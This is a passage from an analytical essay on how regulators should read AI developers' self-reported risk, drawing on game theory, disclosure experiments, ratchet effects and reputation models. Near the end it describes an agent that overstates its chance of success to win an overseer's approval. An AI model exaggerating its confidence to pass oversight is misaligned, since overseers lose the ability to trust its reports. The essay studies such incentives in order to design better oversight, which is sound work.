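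A developer whose true risk is at or below T − c can report it truthfully and pass. A developer with higher risk must either fail or report exactly T − c, since an even lower report would reduce its payoff further without any added benefit. The false report reduces its payoff by k times the squared gap between true and reported risk, so it is worth making if that amount is less than G. Developers whose true risk is up to √(G/k) above T − c therefore all report T − c, and those with higher risk tell the truth and fail.

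Let T = 50, G = 100 and k = 1, so developers are willing to understate their risk by up to 10 points. With no margin, every developer with a true risk between 50 and 60 reports 50 and passes. Many reports are therefore exactly 50, and none are just above it. Researchers have looked for this pattern, called bunching, in pollution audits.

With a margin of 10, a developer has to report a risk of 40 or lower to pass. Developers whose true risk is between 40 and 50 report 40 and pass, as they should. Those above 50 would have to understate their risk by more than 10 points, so they report honestly and fail. The overseer no longer clears a dangerous model, but developers between 40 and 50 now have to send a false report to get the clearance they deserve.

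This works only if every developer is willing to understate its risk. A scrupulous company with a true risk of 45 reports 45, which the overseer treats as 55, and the company fails. A less scrupulous competitor with the same risk reports 40 and passes.

Suppose true risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and half of developers never misstate. With no margin, 5 developers in every 100 pass when they should fail. A margin of 10 prevents those mistakes, but 5 in every 100 then fail when they should pass. If only a fifth of developers understate their risk, the margin prevents 2 false clearances and causes 8 false refusals, so it is worthwhile only when a false clearance is more than four times as bad as a false refusal. That could easily be true of a model that might help someone make a pathogen, but is less obviously true of one that might write a convincing scam email.

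The form of the discount makes no difference here, because only the report needed to pass matters. Adding a margin of 10, weighting the report equally with a prior of 60, and multiplying by 1.25 all turn a report of 40 into 50, so all three require a report of 40 and produce the same pile-up.

### Readers who decode the report, and readers who follow a rule

So far, the overseer has applied its fixed discount without working out what the report implies about the truth. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) combines readers like this with fully strategic ones. Its leading example is a stock analyst who addresses a whole market and cares about its average reaction. Strategic investors work out how much the analyst exaggerates and recover the truth. Naive investors either believe the report or apply a rule of thumb, which can be any rule under which their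 estimate rises with the analyst's claim and never exceeds it.

Call the naive share n, and let naive readers take off a fixed haircut, h. Misstatement itself costs nothing. The sender wants the average response to be t + b. The strategic share, 1 − n, will respond with t whatever the inflated wording, so the naive readers have to supply the whole bias:

(1 − n) × t + n × (m − h) = t + b

This gives m − t = b/n + h, so the haircut h adds to the exaggeration. Kartik and colleagues state the result for readers who believe everything, where inflation is b/n, and the result with a haircut follows directly from one of their proofs.

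The same thing happens in reverse for a developer that wants to look safe. If b = −10 and half of its readers are naive, it understates its risk by 20 points. Naive readers act on a figure 20 points too low and the others act on the true figure, so the average is 10 points too low, as the developer wanted. If the naive readers learn to add 5 points, the developer understates by 25, and they still act on a figure 20 points too low. The core formula gives the same full offset when w = 1 and k = 0.

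The developer understates risk more when fewer readers are naive. If only a quarter are naive, it understates by 40, because each naive reader has to be misled further to produce the same average. Naive readers are therefore worse off when other readers become more sophisticated. A public risk report has a mixed audience of specialists who know how to read it and legislators or customers who may not.

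The developer does less well if it faces one reader who is naive with probability n. It understates by the same amount, but a strategic reader now acts on a higher figure than the developer wants, and a naive reader on a lower one. The developer's average loss is b²(1/n − 1). With b = −10 and n = 1/4, the loss is 300, compared with 100 if the reader always knew the truth. The developer can't avoid this loss by reporting accurately, because a strategic reader expects it to understate and would adjust even an accurate figure upward.

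Kartik and colleagues argue that if every investor were strategic, a bank's conflict of interest would only make its research less informative, so the bank would have a reason to separate its analysts from its dealmakers. But when some investors are naive, a bank that profits from misleading them may prefer not to. Requiring this separation then protects naive investors without harming those who could already decode the research. An equivalent rule for AI companies would separate the people who assess a model's risk from those who sell it.

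They also solved a version in which every reader is strategic and lying reduces the sender's payoff. On a long reporting scale, the exaggeration settles at b/k. This matches the accurate margin of −b/k in the core model and explains why a developer might accept it. With b = −10 and k = 1, the overseer expects every report to be 10 points too low. If a developer with a true risk of 50 honestly reported 50, the overseer would treat it as a 60. The developer's loss would be 400, compared with 200 if it reported 40 like everyone else in its position.

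### Reports that pile up at the bottom of the scale

These results require a scale with no end. A developer with a true risk of 6 can't understate it by 10 if the lowest possible report is zero. Kartik proved that when the scale ends at the most favorable type's true rating, lying costs can't keep every type distinguishable, however high they are. Senders who want to look good have to exaggerate to set themselves apart from less favorable types, but the end of the scale limits how far they can exaggerate, so those nearest the favorable end all make the most favorable claim.

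As a result, reports from developers that want to look safe cluster at zero. With b = −10 and k = 1 on the 100-point scale, Kartik's formula for evenly spread risks gives a boundary of about 13.8. Developers whose risk is below that all report zero. Those just above it understate their risk by about 10, so the lowest report other than zero is about 3.8.

The overseer in this model is fully rational and reads a report of zero as 6.9, the average true risk of the developers who report zero. A developer with a true risk of 13.8 can report 3.8 and be treated as a 13.8, or report zero and be treated as a 6.9. Its loss is 200 either way. If the overseer instead added a fixed 10 to every report, it would read zero as 10, and only developers with a true risk below 10 would report zero.

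More developers report zero risk when the penalty for lying is smaller. At k = 0.25, every developer with a true risk below about 38 does so. A regulator can then infer little more from a report of zero than that the developer's true risk is in the lowest two-fifths of the scale. Reports of the highest risks remain much more informative.

Even so, an overseer that can decode these reports does better than one that requires true ones. At k = 1, its typical error across the whole scale is about 1.5 points, all of it from the group at zero. The discount that makes a developer with b = −10 tell the truth leaves the overseer 10 points off every time, because it amounts to letting the developer make the decision. Kartik compared the two arrangements directly. In the evenly spread example, once k reaches 0.25, the overseer does better by hearing inflated reports and deciding for itself than by handing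 over the decision, whatever the size of the bias.

This result depends on an overseer that knows b and k. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, put a possibly naive reader on a scale with an end and found a similar pile-up. Translated to a developer with b = −10:

| Chance that the overseer believes the report | Understatement away from the end | Developers that all report zero |
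|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | True risk below 10 |
| 50% | 20 | True risk below 24 |
| 30% | 33 | True risk below 35 |

As the reader becomes more likely to be sophisticated, the developer's claims become more extreme, and it reports zero for a larger part of the scale. Ottaviani and Squintani concluded that educating naive readers can make a report less informative, while reducing the sender's bias makes it more informative. They also found that a reader who is certain to be naive does better than one who is certain to be strategic. On this scale, the fully naive overseer is never off by more than 10 points. In the earlier two-message example, with the same bias and no penalty for misreporting, the strategic overseer's typical error was about 18 points.

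A regulator still couldn't safely take every report at face value, because the comparison assumes that the developer wants the regulator to believe a figure only 10 points below the truth. A developer that wanted the regulator to believe the lowest possible figure would report zero if it knew the regulator would accept any report.

### Advisers whose conflict of interest was disclosed

Laboratory experiments indirectly test the case of the developer with a target. An adviser who learns that the listener has been warned about the adviser's conflict of interest should expect a discount and exaggerate more. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reported that advisers did so. The details below come from Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title.

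The participants, 147 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University, advised on or estimated the value of six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it from about three feet away for ten seconds, along with one adviser's written suggestion, and earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers were also paid more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was too high, up to $5.50 for an estimate more than $5 above the true value. The reward for high estimates rose by less with each step and then stopped rising, so these advisers had something like a target.

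In only one of the two groups with a conflict of interest, a note directly under the adviser's suggestion told the estimator how the adviser earned money. Advisers also gave a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate, which let the experimenters separate exaggeration from honest error.

| Average per jar | No conflict, disclosed | Conflict, undisclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
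| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Gap between suggestion and estimator's answer | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4.00. Estimators moved only about $2.50 further from the suggestions they received, and that increase wasn't statistically significant. The increase in their errors was statistically significant.

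Nearly everyone undervalued the jars, whose true values averaged $18.16, so inflated suggestions sometimes brought estimators closer to the truth by accident. Cain therefore describes a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers had better information, including the prices of comparable homes, and stayed with the same estimator for all four rounds. They wrote out the disclosure by hand.

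Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested prices $31,351 above their own private estimates when the conflict wasn't disclosed and $51,562 above them when it was. With disclosure, estimators discounted the advice significantly more, by about $25,600 instead of $11,200, but they still earned less, 87 cents a house instead of $1.37. Their average estimate was about $8,400 higher with disclosure, though that difference could have been due to chance.

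In the coin experiment, advice rose, as the formula predicts, but by more than the measured discount, which is harder to explain. A developer that correctly expects a fixed discount of 5 points moves its report by at most 5. That can cancel the discount but not outweigh it, so the overseer's figure shouldn't end up more favorable to the developer than it would have been without a discount. The extra increase happened either because the advisers expected estimators to distrust them more than the estimators actually did, or because disclosure made exaggeration feel more acceptable.

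Cain and colleagues proposed both strategic exaggeration and this second effect, which they called moral licensing. In the model, moral licensing is a fall in k. An adviser with b = +10 and k = 1 overstates by 5 to a listener who believes everything. If the listener takes off 5, the adviser overstates by 7.5 and the listener's error shrinks to 2.5. But if the warning also eases the adviser's conscience, so that k falls to 0.25, the adviser overstates by 12 and the listener's error grows to 7, more than the original 5. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both mechanisms in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

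Readers may have a simpler problem, which is that they stay close to a number even when they mean to discount it. Cain also describes an experiment with Moore in which 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from a person trying to push their answer up, some that the person was trying to push it down, and others that the suggestion was random. The suggestions strongly influenced their answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

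Disclosure doesn't make advice worse in every experiment. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found that deceptive advice was equally common with and without disclosure. They also measured what advisers expected listeners to do, to separate strategic responses from moral ones. Advisers didn't expect a drastic reaction to disclosure and didn't consider deception more acceptable because of it. The formula gives the same result when neither the expected discount nor k changes, so the experiment is evidence against the idea that a warning reliably changes either one. It is weaker evidence about how advisers would respond to a discount they did expect.

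Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* found that advisers gave more biased advice when their conflict of interest was disclosed, even though clients could rate them. Its 72 participants acted as advisers or clients. An adviser earned 75 cents when a client chose to consult them, and another 50 cents if the client then picked a particular jar of coins. When clients weren't told about this bonus, advisers showed no measurable bias towards that jar. When clients were told, advisers valued the same jar 51.7 cents higher if it carried the bonus. This is a small effect, since the jars were worth nearly $18 on average. Given the same advice, clients who knew about the bonus were, if anything, more likely to pick the jar that paid the adviser, so the advisers weren't responding to tougher clients.

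Part of the disagreement may come from how clearly an experiment signals dishonesty. Cain and Banker (2020) argued in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in laboratories that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Uncertainty about motives can also make advice worse. Chung and Harbaugh (2017) found in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts* that decision makers partly discounted recommendations that suited a biased expert, and that biased experts lied even more when the decision maker was unsure whether they were biased.

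None of these experimenters told advisers that the listener would add or subtract a set amount, so they tested expected distrust, which is less specific than a fixed discount. Regulators also differ from students estimating the value of a jar of coins. An AI company's interest in its own risk report is already known, so there may be no moment of disclosure to ease anyone's conscience. Cain also expected disclosure to help readers who know how much to discount, such as institutional investors, experienced lawyers and managers in government agencies. An agency that reads these reports every few months could become that kind of reader if it eventually learns how risky the models were.

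## Updating the discount each round, or fixing it in advance

An overseer that discovers it was misled will want to correct for it next time, and the developer will then adjust to the new correction. The overseer can keep revising until neither side changes its behavior, or it can choose a rule at the start and keep to it. Keeping to a fixed rule can leave the overseer better informed than revising would.

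### Setting each margin to the last understatement

Suppose the overseer learns the true risk after each report and sets its next safety margin equal to the understatement it has just found. The developer wants the overseer to act on a figure 10 points below the truth (b = −10), has a misstatement cost of k = 1, and thinks only about the current round. The true risk is 50 in every round.

| Round | Margin | Report | Overseer acts on | Developer's loss |
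|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 45 | 45 | 50 |
| 2 | 5 | 42.5 | 47.5 | 112.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 41.3 | 48.8 | 153.1 |
| 4 | 8.75 | 40.6 | 49.4 | 175.8 |
| At rest | 10 | 40 | 50 | 200 |

The margins stop moving when the understatement equals the margin already in place. That happens at −b/k, the accurate margin from the single-round model. An overseer that knew b and k could have set this margin at once, but updating lets an overseer reach it without knowing either. Updating can be slow, though, because each round closes only a share k/(1 + k) of the remaining distance. If k = 0.1, the margin eventually settles at 100, but it reaches only 61 after ten revisions. If k = 0, the margins never settle because each is 10 points larger than the last, and the developer's reports reach the bottom of the scale in the fifth round.

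At the resting point, the overseer is no longer misled, but the developer has a loss of 200. Half of that comes from the overseer acting on the true figure, which the developer would suffer even if everyone were honest. The other half comes from making a misstatement that now achieves nothing. The developer can't avoid this second loss by reporting honestly on its own, because the overseer would read an honest 50 as 60. In general, the second loss is b²/k. It is largest when each point of misstatement adds least to the developer's loss, because the developer then understates the risk by much more.

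Updating works much faster on a developer that gains equally from every point. Its report doesn't change with the margin, so the overseer needs to make only one correction.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys computer science research on predictions that change the behavior they are meant to predict, including a general version of this result. Repeatedly refitting a rule to the latest data makes the rule settle if people's behavior isn't too sensitive to it. In the margin example, that condition means an extra point of margin must add less than a point of understatement, which is true whenever k is above zero. But a quite different rule might do better, and the data produced under the settled rule would give the overseer no reason to change it.

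Pass-or-fail decisions can prevent the overseer from settling at all. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, a 2026 paper on this kind of updating, points out that thresholds often make behavior jump, and that there may then be no stable rule. A developer that needs to get under a threshold of 50, and will understate by up to 10 points to do it, shows how. Its true risk is 56:

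- With no margin, it reports 50 and passes. The overseer later finds the 6-point understatement and adds a margin of 6.
- The developer would now have to report 44, which is 12 points too low. It gives up, reports 56 and fails. The overseer finds an honest report and removes the margin.

The margin alternates between 0 and 6 forever, and the overseer wrongly clears the model every other round. A permanent margin of 5 would end this, because the developer would have to understate the risk by 11 points to get the model cleared, and so would always tell the truth. But every check would then find an accurate report, so the margin would look unnecessary.

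In all of these examples, the overseer sees the truth after each round. With AI risk, it may see only whether something went wrong, which makes small distortions hard to detect. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows that when someone reports a probability, an observer needs about four times as many outcomes to detect a distortion half the size. In the first example, the overseer's remaining error halves every round, so later corrections would need far more evidence than early ones, and for catastrophes we hope never to have that evidence.

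### A lower weight than looks best afterwards

A single margin can't correct every report accurately when some developers shade their reports more than others. A low figure might come from a safe model or from a company that shades heavily. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, studied this problem for decision makers such as search engines, which rank websites that differ both in quality and in how hard their owners work to raise their ranking. They found that the decision maker should commit to giving such data less weight than will look best once the data arrive. For a regulator, this means announcing a rule for reading reports and keeping to it even when another reading would later look better.

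Their simplest case fits developers that gain from every point, since these developers shade in proportion to the weight, w, that the overseer gives the report. Measure true risk, t, from its average, in units that make its variance 1. Suppose the overseer has already corrected for the average amount of shading, and let s describe how a particular developer differs from that average. A developer with a negative s understates more than most. The corrected report is

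m = t + w × s

where s also has mean zero and variance 1 and is unrelated to t. The overseer acts on a = w × m. Its error is a − t = w²s − (1 − w)t, so its average squared error is

(1 − w)² + w⁴

The first term is the harm from responding too little to real differences in risk. The second is the harm from responding to differences in shading.

Consider first an overseer that takes the reports as given. Developers wrote them expecting a weight of w, and the overseer now picks whatever weight, v, gives the smallest error, (1 − v)² + v²w². The best choice satisfies 1 − v = vw². The rule is self-consistent when the overseer wants to use exactly the weight that developers expected, so that v = w:

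1 − w = w³, which gives w ≈ 0.68

An overseer that commits chooses w before developers write, so it takes account of how the weight changes their reports. It minimizes (1 − w)² + w⁴ directly. Setting the slope, −2(1 − w) + 4w³, to zero gives

1 − w = 2w³, and so w ≈ 0.59

The two conditions differ by a factor of two because only the committed overseer counts the extra shading that a higher weight brings.

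| Rule | Weight | Error from real differences | Error from shading | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore reports | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Believe reports | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-consistent | 0.68 | 0.101 | 0.217 | 0.318 |
| Committed | 0.59 | 0.168 | 0.121 | 0.289 |

Here, believing corrected reports in full is as bad as ignoring them. If an overseer started by believing them in full and then refit its weight on them each round, the weight would move to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.61, and eventually settle at 0.68.

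Frankel and Kartik explain why lowering the weight from its self-consistent value must help. At that value, the overseer already makes the best use of the reports it has, so lowering the weight slightly does almost no harm. But it reduces shading straight away, which makes the reports more informative. The gains outweigh the losses until the weight reaches 0.59.

Commitment reduces the squared error modestly in this example, by about 9%. When shading is unrelated to true risk, the committed weight is always at least about 79% of the self-consistent one, however easy the reports are to manipulate. Commitment can matter much more if the most dangerous developers also shade the most. Frankel and Kartik construct an extreme case of this kind in which the self-consistent rule is hardly better than ignoring the data, while the committed rule is almost perfect. If all developers shade equally, commitment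 adds nothing here because the overseer can undo the shading.

The lower weight also makes the reports more accurate. Shading is proportional to w, so lowering w from 0.68 to 0.59 reduces shading by about 14%. An overseer that cared about accuracy for its own sake, perhaps because customers and investors read the same reports, would set the weight lower still. But an overseer that mainly wanted to learn which companies shade their reports should raise the weight, since stronger incentives to shade make those companies easier to identify.

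*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) reports a similar benefit when the decision is whether to approve or reject a policy. A proposer picks the policy, and a responder who may not know what is in it decides whether to approve it. If she would otherwise sometimes approve without information, she does better by committing to reject when uninformed, because the proposer then offers moderate policies more often. In some examples, the proposer also gains.

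### Whether a regulator can keep to its rule

Once developers have written their reports for a weight of 0.59, the overseer could reduce its squared error from 0.289 to 0.258 by giving them a weight of 0.74 instead. But if developers expect this, they shade their reports more, and the overseer soon returns to a weight of 0.68. To benefit from the lower weight, the overseer has to publicly keep to it every time, even though this leaves useful information unused.

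Economists studying central planning doubted that officials could commit in advance. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, assumed that a planner can't commit to how it will revise its demands on a firm. In an earlier version of the paper, Freixas and colleagues suggested that this is because a planner is free to change its own schemes and a successor may not feel bound by them. They added that long-term plans are hard to design, especially when the planner expects to learn new things, because it must then specify in advance how it will respond to each of them.

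These reasons apply with some force to AI. AI systems and reporting rules change from year to year, so a promise to read reports the same way for a decade wouldn't be credible and probably wouldn't be wise. A promise covering one reporting cycle might be credible and wise. In the simple model, one cycle is enough, because the overseer only has to keep its word about reports that developers have already written.

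It also helps to choose a rule that outsiders can check. Frankel and Kartik acknowledge that more complicated rules would typically be more accurate than the straight-line rules they study, but simple rules are easier to verify and commit to. A developer can check whether an agency has applied a published table of weights for different kinds of evidence, but nobody can check whether it has kept a promise to "exercise appropriate skepticism".

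Committing to a lower weight is also harder when several regulators read the same reports. In Frankel and Kartik's account, a bank that commits to underusing credit scores gives rival lenders an advantage, so a competitive market tends towards the self-consistent weight. Regulators in Sacramento, Albany and Brussels don't compete for customers, but they face a similar problem. If one of them lowers its weight, only its own decisions suffer from ignoring good information, while all of them benefit from better public reports. They would need to agree on a rule to get the full gain.

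### Whether developers would game a published rule

Developers can respond precisely to a rule they have read. The usual response is to keep the rule secret and change it often, as lenders and technology companies do with their scoring systems. In Kenya, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) instead tested publishing a rule that already accounted for gaming, in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*.

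Their 1,557 participants installed a smartphone app that recorded how they used their phones. The researchers first paid people to change particular habits, such as making more calls, to measure how hard each habit was to fake. They then offered rewards of up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings to anyone the app classified as, for example, a high earner. When some participants also learned how the app made its guess, the predictions of standard methods got about 23% worse. The predictions of rules that accounted for how hard each habit was to fake got only about 8% worse.

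So publication did do some harm, but most of it came from using a rule designed as if nobody would respond to it. A regulator has fewer companies to study and can't pay them to distort their safety reports as an experiment, so it would have to estimate their incentives from past cases.

For approval decisions, the overseer can raise the threshold by the most an agent would exaggerate. In Lovén and Tarkoma's main example, an agent reports the probability that an action will succeed. It loses the square of any exaggeration, and approval is worth 0.09 to it, so it will exaggerate by up to 0.3. An overseer that wants to approve everything with a true probability above 0.4 can set the threshold at 0.7. Agents with true probabilities between 0.4 and 0.7 all report 0.7 and pass, and the rest tell the truth. The overseer makes no mistakes, and it doesn't need to know how the true probabilities are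 distributed.

One suggested use is a regulator authorizing a self-reported risk assessment. The regulator has to know how much the developer values approval relative to what it loses by misstating its assessment. Otherwise, it will set the approval threshold in the wrong place. Other readers also lose information, since a published 0.7 could stand for any estimate from 0.4 to 0.7. This approach therefore suits a report that serves only one decision, but most AI risk reports have several audiences.

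### Who pays for a uniform rule

A bar that sorts perfectly for the overseer can still burden those who deserve to pass. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) use "social burden" to mean the cost to qualified people of getting the correct decision. They proved that, for a broad class of cost functions, guarding against gaming can't make an institution more accurate without raising this burden.

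In the earlier example with a threshold of 50, a margin of 10 means that safe developers whose risk is between 40 and 50 must report 40 to pass. They lose 33 on average by misstating their risk, a third of the value of clearance. Milli and colleagues argue that institutions should often choose a policy between ignoring gaming and doing everything possible to defeat it.

The burden is also uneven. Suppose two developers each gain 100 from clearance. The first has k = 1 and will understate its risk by up to 10 points, while the second, which is more scrupulous, has k = 4 and will understate by at most 5. The right margin is 10 for the first and 5 for the second. If the overseer uses 7.5 for both, the less scrupulous developer passes with a true risk of up to 52.5, while the more scrupulous one fails above 47.5.

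Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, found that a decision maker who must use the same rule for two groups makes errors in both directions whenever one group can manipulate more easily than the other, even if the decision maker knows how easily each can do it. Their example was students who can afford test preparation and students who can't, and they considered subsidizing the second group. In some cases the subsidy left both groups worse off and helped only the decision maker. The subsidy doesn't carry over to AI companies, since it would mean paying careful ones to understate their risks, but the point about a common rule still applies.

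A low committed weight can be less harsh on honest companies than the self-consistent one. If a developer of average risk shades one standard deviation less than its peers (s = 1), an overseer that corrects for average shading overestimates the developer's risk by w². That overestimate is 0.47 standard deviations at the self-consistent weight and 0.35 at the committed one. But the lower weight also gives a safe developer less credit for being safe.

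The overseer can reduce both problems by varying the discount with the quality of the evidence. Frankel and Kartik suggest relying less on the data that are easiest to manipulate. A credit score, for example, might give more weight to the length of someone's credit history than to how much of their credit they are using this month. If q measures how easily a developer can shade a particular kind of evidence, so that m = t + q × w × s, then the committed weight satisfies 1 − w = 2q²w³.

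| Ease of shading (q) | Self-consistent weight | Committed weight | Squared error with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

The top row might describe a test that an outside laboratory has rerun, and the bottom row a general assurance that a model is safe. Under such a scale, an honest developer can get a smaller discount by supplying evidence that would be hard to slant, which it can't do under a blanket rule. The overseer would also find it much easier to keep its commitment at the top of the table, where the committed and self-consistent weights are nearly the same.

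### When candor tightens the next rule

So far the developer has considered only the current round. If it also considers later rounds, it may understate risk less under an overseer that updates the discount. Suppose the first example has two equally important rounds, and the developer knows that the overseer will discover any understatement after the first and add it as a margin in the second. The developer now understates by 2 points in the first round instead of 5, because each point of understatement increases the margin in the second.

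This depends on the overseer discovering the understatement for itself. Suppose it can learn about the understatement only if the developer admits it. A margin of 5 would then raise the developer's loss in the next round from 50 to 112.5, an increase of 62.5, and the total increase would be larger if the margin stayed in place for several rounds. The developer will therefore admit the understatement only if staying silent would add more than that to its losses.

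Economists call this the ratchet effect. Managers in planned economies learned that exceeding a target would bring a higher one the next year, so they held back. In Freixas and colleagues' model, a planner deals with a firm for two periods without knowing whether the firm is efficient. An efficient firm can produce as little as an inefficient one would in the first period, giving up some profit to avoid tougher terms in the second. It hides its efficiency if the later gain exceeds the profit it gives up. In intermediate cases, it hides its efficiency some of the time and reveals it the rest.

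The planner usually does best to pay more for information at the start. Under fairly mild conditions, it offers a first-period bonus at least as high as the one it would choose if there were no second period. Sometimes it does better to set terms so harsh that an inefficient firm would shut down, because an efficient firm could then pass as inefficient only by producing nothing. A planner that could commit to its terms in advance would always do at least as well as one that couldn't. In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, Laffont and Tirole (1985) reached a bleaker result for a related model, in which no first-period scheme leads every type of firm to reveal its type.

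An AI developer could face the same choice about what it tells a regulator. If it volunteers a worrying result from a new kind of test, the next rule may require that test for every model. If it shows that it can reduce a risk cheaply, that reduction may become the minimum standard. Freixas and colleagues saw similar problems in the regulation of prices and car emissions. A regulator that wants candor could promise that, for a fixed period, it won't use voluntary disclosures against the company that made them. This would be a limited and fairly credible commitment.

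The regulator could also base every developer's margin on the industry's average understatement. With ten similar developers, admitting to a point of understatement would add only a tenth of a point to a developer's next margin, so it would have little reason to stay silent. It would also have less reason to report accurately in the first place. In the two-round example, each developer would understate by about 4.6 points instead of 2, and any developer that told the truth would get the same margin as the rest.

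## Reputation, and reports that investors also read

An overseer that catches a developer in a false report can stop believing that developer instead of adjusting a margin. A developer that needs the overseer's trust next year may then report accurately, even if a false report would benefit it now. Economists have studied when this works and have also found cases where concern for reputation makes advice worse.

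### When future trust outweighs today's gain

Suppose that understating the risk in one report gains the developer G. With probability q, the overseer discovers the understatement and can show that the developer knew better. It then stops trusting the developer, which costs the developer V in every later period. If d is the weight that the developer gives the next period relative to this one, the period after that has a weight of d², and so on. The whole stream of losses is worth V(d + d² + d³ + ...), or Vd/(1 − d), so accurate reporting lasts when

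G ≤ qVd/(1 − d)

With G = 10, q = 0.5 and d = 0.9, the right-hand side is 4.5 × V. If V = 3, the developer risks losing 13.5 to gain 10, so it tells the truth. If V = 1.5, it risks only 6.75 and understates. The break-even value is about 2.2, and it changes a great deal with the other two numbers:

| Weight on the next period (d) | V needed if the overseer catches half of false reports | V needed if it catches a tenth |
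|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 100 |

A low d can come from impatience or from doubt that the relationship will last. A developer that expects one company to win the AI race within a few years, or expects new rules to replace the current ones, has little reason to protect its standing with today's regulator. Slow discovery has a similar effect. If the losses start four periods after the false report instead of one, the developer with V = 3 risks about 9.8 instead of 13.5, and understating becomes worthwhile.

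V is the difference between how the overseer treats a developer it trusts and how it treats one it has caught. A discount on everyone's reports can shrink that difference. Suppose each point off the overseer's figure is worth 0.5 to the developer, and the developer can plausibly understate risk by at most 20 points, so G = 10. The true risk of its models averages 50. Once the overseer catches the developer, it ignores the developer's reports and always acts on 56, which is 6 points worse for the developer on average. V is therefore 3, and the developer reports accurately.

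Now the overseer adds a safety margin of 3 to every trusted report. A trusted developer's average figure rises to 53, just 3 points below that of a developer the overseer has caught, and V falls to 1.5. Understating by 20 points still gains 10, so the developer starts understating. The overseer, which used to act on the right figure, now acts on one 17 points too low. It could have kept the reports accurate by also raising the figure for untrusted developers from 56 to at least 57.5.

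Giving every report less weight does not cause this problem here. If the overseer gives reports half weight and has a prior estimate of 56, V again falls to 1.5, but a 20-point understatement moves the overseer's figure by only 10 points, so G falls to 5. The developer would risk 6.75 to gain 5, so it keeps telling the truth. The drawback is that the overseer makes only half use of reports it could have believed.

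### Building credibility and spending it

The gain from a false report varies. In this example, a developer with V = 3 tells the truth when a false report would gain it less than 13.5, and misleads the overseer when it would gain more. Sobel studied this kind of behavior in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985). A decision maker doesn't know whether an adviser is a friend who shares the decision maker's aims or an enemy with opposite ones, but learns after each decision whether the advice was true. The enemy builds credibility by giving accurate advice for a while, then lies when the stakes are high. The decision maker never listens to the enemy again, but by then the enemy has what it wanted.

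A clean record may therefore be weak evidence of honesty. Suppose an overseer thinks a developer is equally likely to be honest or an opportunist. If opportunists misstate a fifth of their reports on routine models and the overseer catches every misstatement, ten accurate reports raise the chance that the developer is honest to 90%. If opportunists protect their reputations by telling the truth about every routine model, ten accurate reports leave that chance at 50%. An overseer with time to check only one report should probably choose the one where the developer has the most to gain from a misstatement, even if the developer's record is perfect.

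Sobel's decision maker recognizes a lie as soon as the truth comes out. Roland Benabou and Guy Laroque dropped this assumption in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992), which extends Sobel's model to company insiders and market "gurus" whose information is imperfect. Honest gurus sometimes make wrong forecasts, so investors can't be sure that a wrong forecast was a lie, and an opportunist can mislead them repeatedly.

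AI risk assessments are also imperfect. Suppose the overseer is 90% sure that a developer is honest. Suppose also that honest developers' assessments prove right 80% of the time, and opportunists' assessments 60% of the time. After one wrong assessment, the overseer should still be 82% sure that the developer is honest. If honest developers were right 99% of the time, the same mistake would reduce its confidence to 18%. Better methods of measuring risk would therefore make reputation a stronger restraint, in addition to their direct benefits.

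### Developers who fear sounding alarmist

Reputation can also distort the reports of a developer that wants the overseer to get the right answer. In *Political Correctness* (2001), the economist Stephen Morris models an adviser who shares the decision maker's goals. The decision maker suspects that the adviser may be biased towards one option. Recommending that option would strengthen the suspicion, so the adviser may recommend the other one, against the evidence, to have more influence over later decisions.

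For AI risk, an overseer might suspect that a developer is an alarmist. Suppose the overseer thinks that 80% of developers are sincere and report what their tests show, while the other 20% warn about every model they build. The sincere developers' tests are right 80% of the time.

| What the developer reports, and what happens | Overseer's belief that it is sincere |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% |
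| A warning, and the danger proves real | 76% |
| A warning, and no danger appears | 44% |
| Reassurance | 100% |

Even a correct warning leaves the developer slightly less trusted than before, because an alarmist always warns about a dangerous model, while a sincere developer's tests miss the danger a fifth of the time. The developer can lose more trust when the warning works, since an overseer that takes precautions and sees nothing go wrong may conclude that there was never any danger.

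A sincere developer that values its influence enough will start to hold back warnings. Reassurance then becomes less informative too, because some of it comes from developers who have seen real danger. Morris proved that when an adviser cares enough about reputation, the advice conveys no information.

If an overseer discounts alarming reports, perhaps because it has heard that AI companies' warnings are marketing, a sincere developer has even less reason to warn. A warning now affects the overseer's decision less but still makes the developer look alarmist. If the overseer instead mainly suspects developers of understating risk, a sincere developer may overstate it to avoid that suspicion.

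### AI agents that report their own confidence

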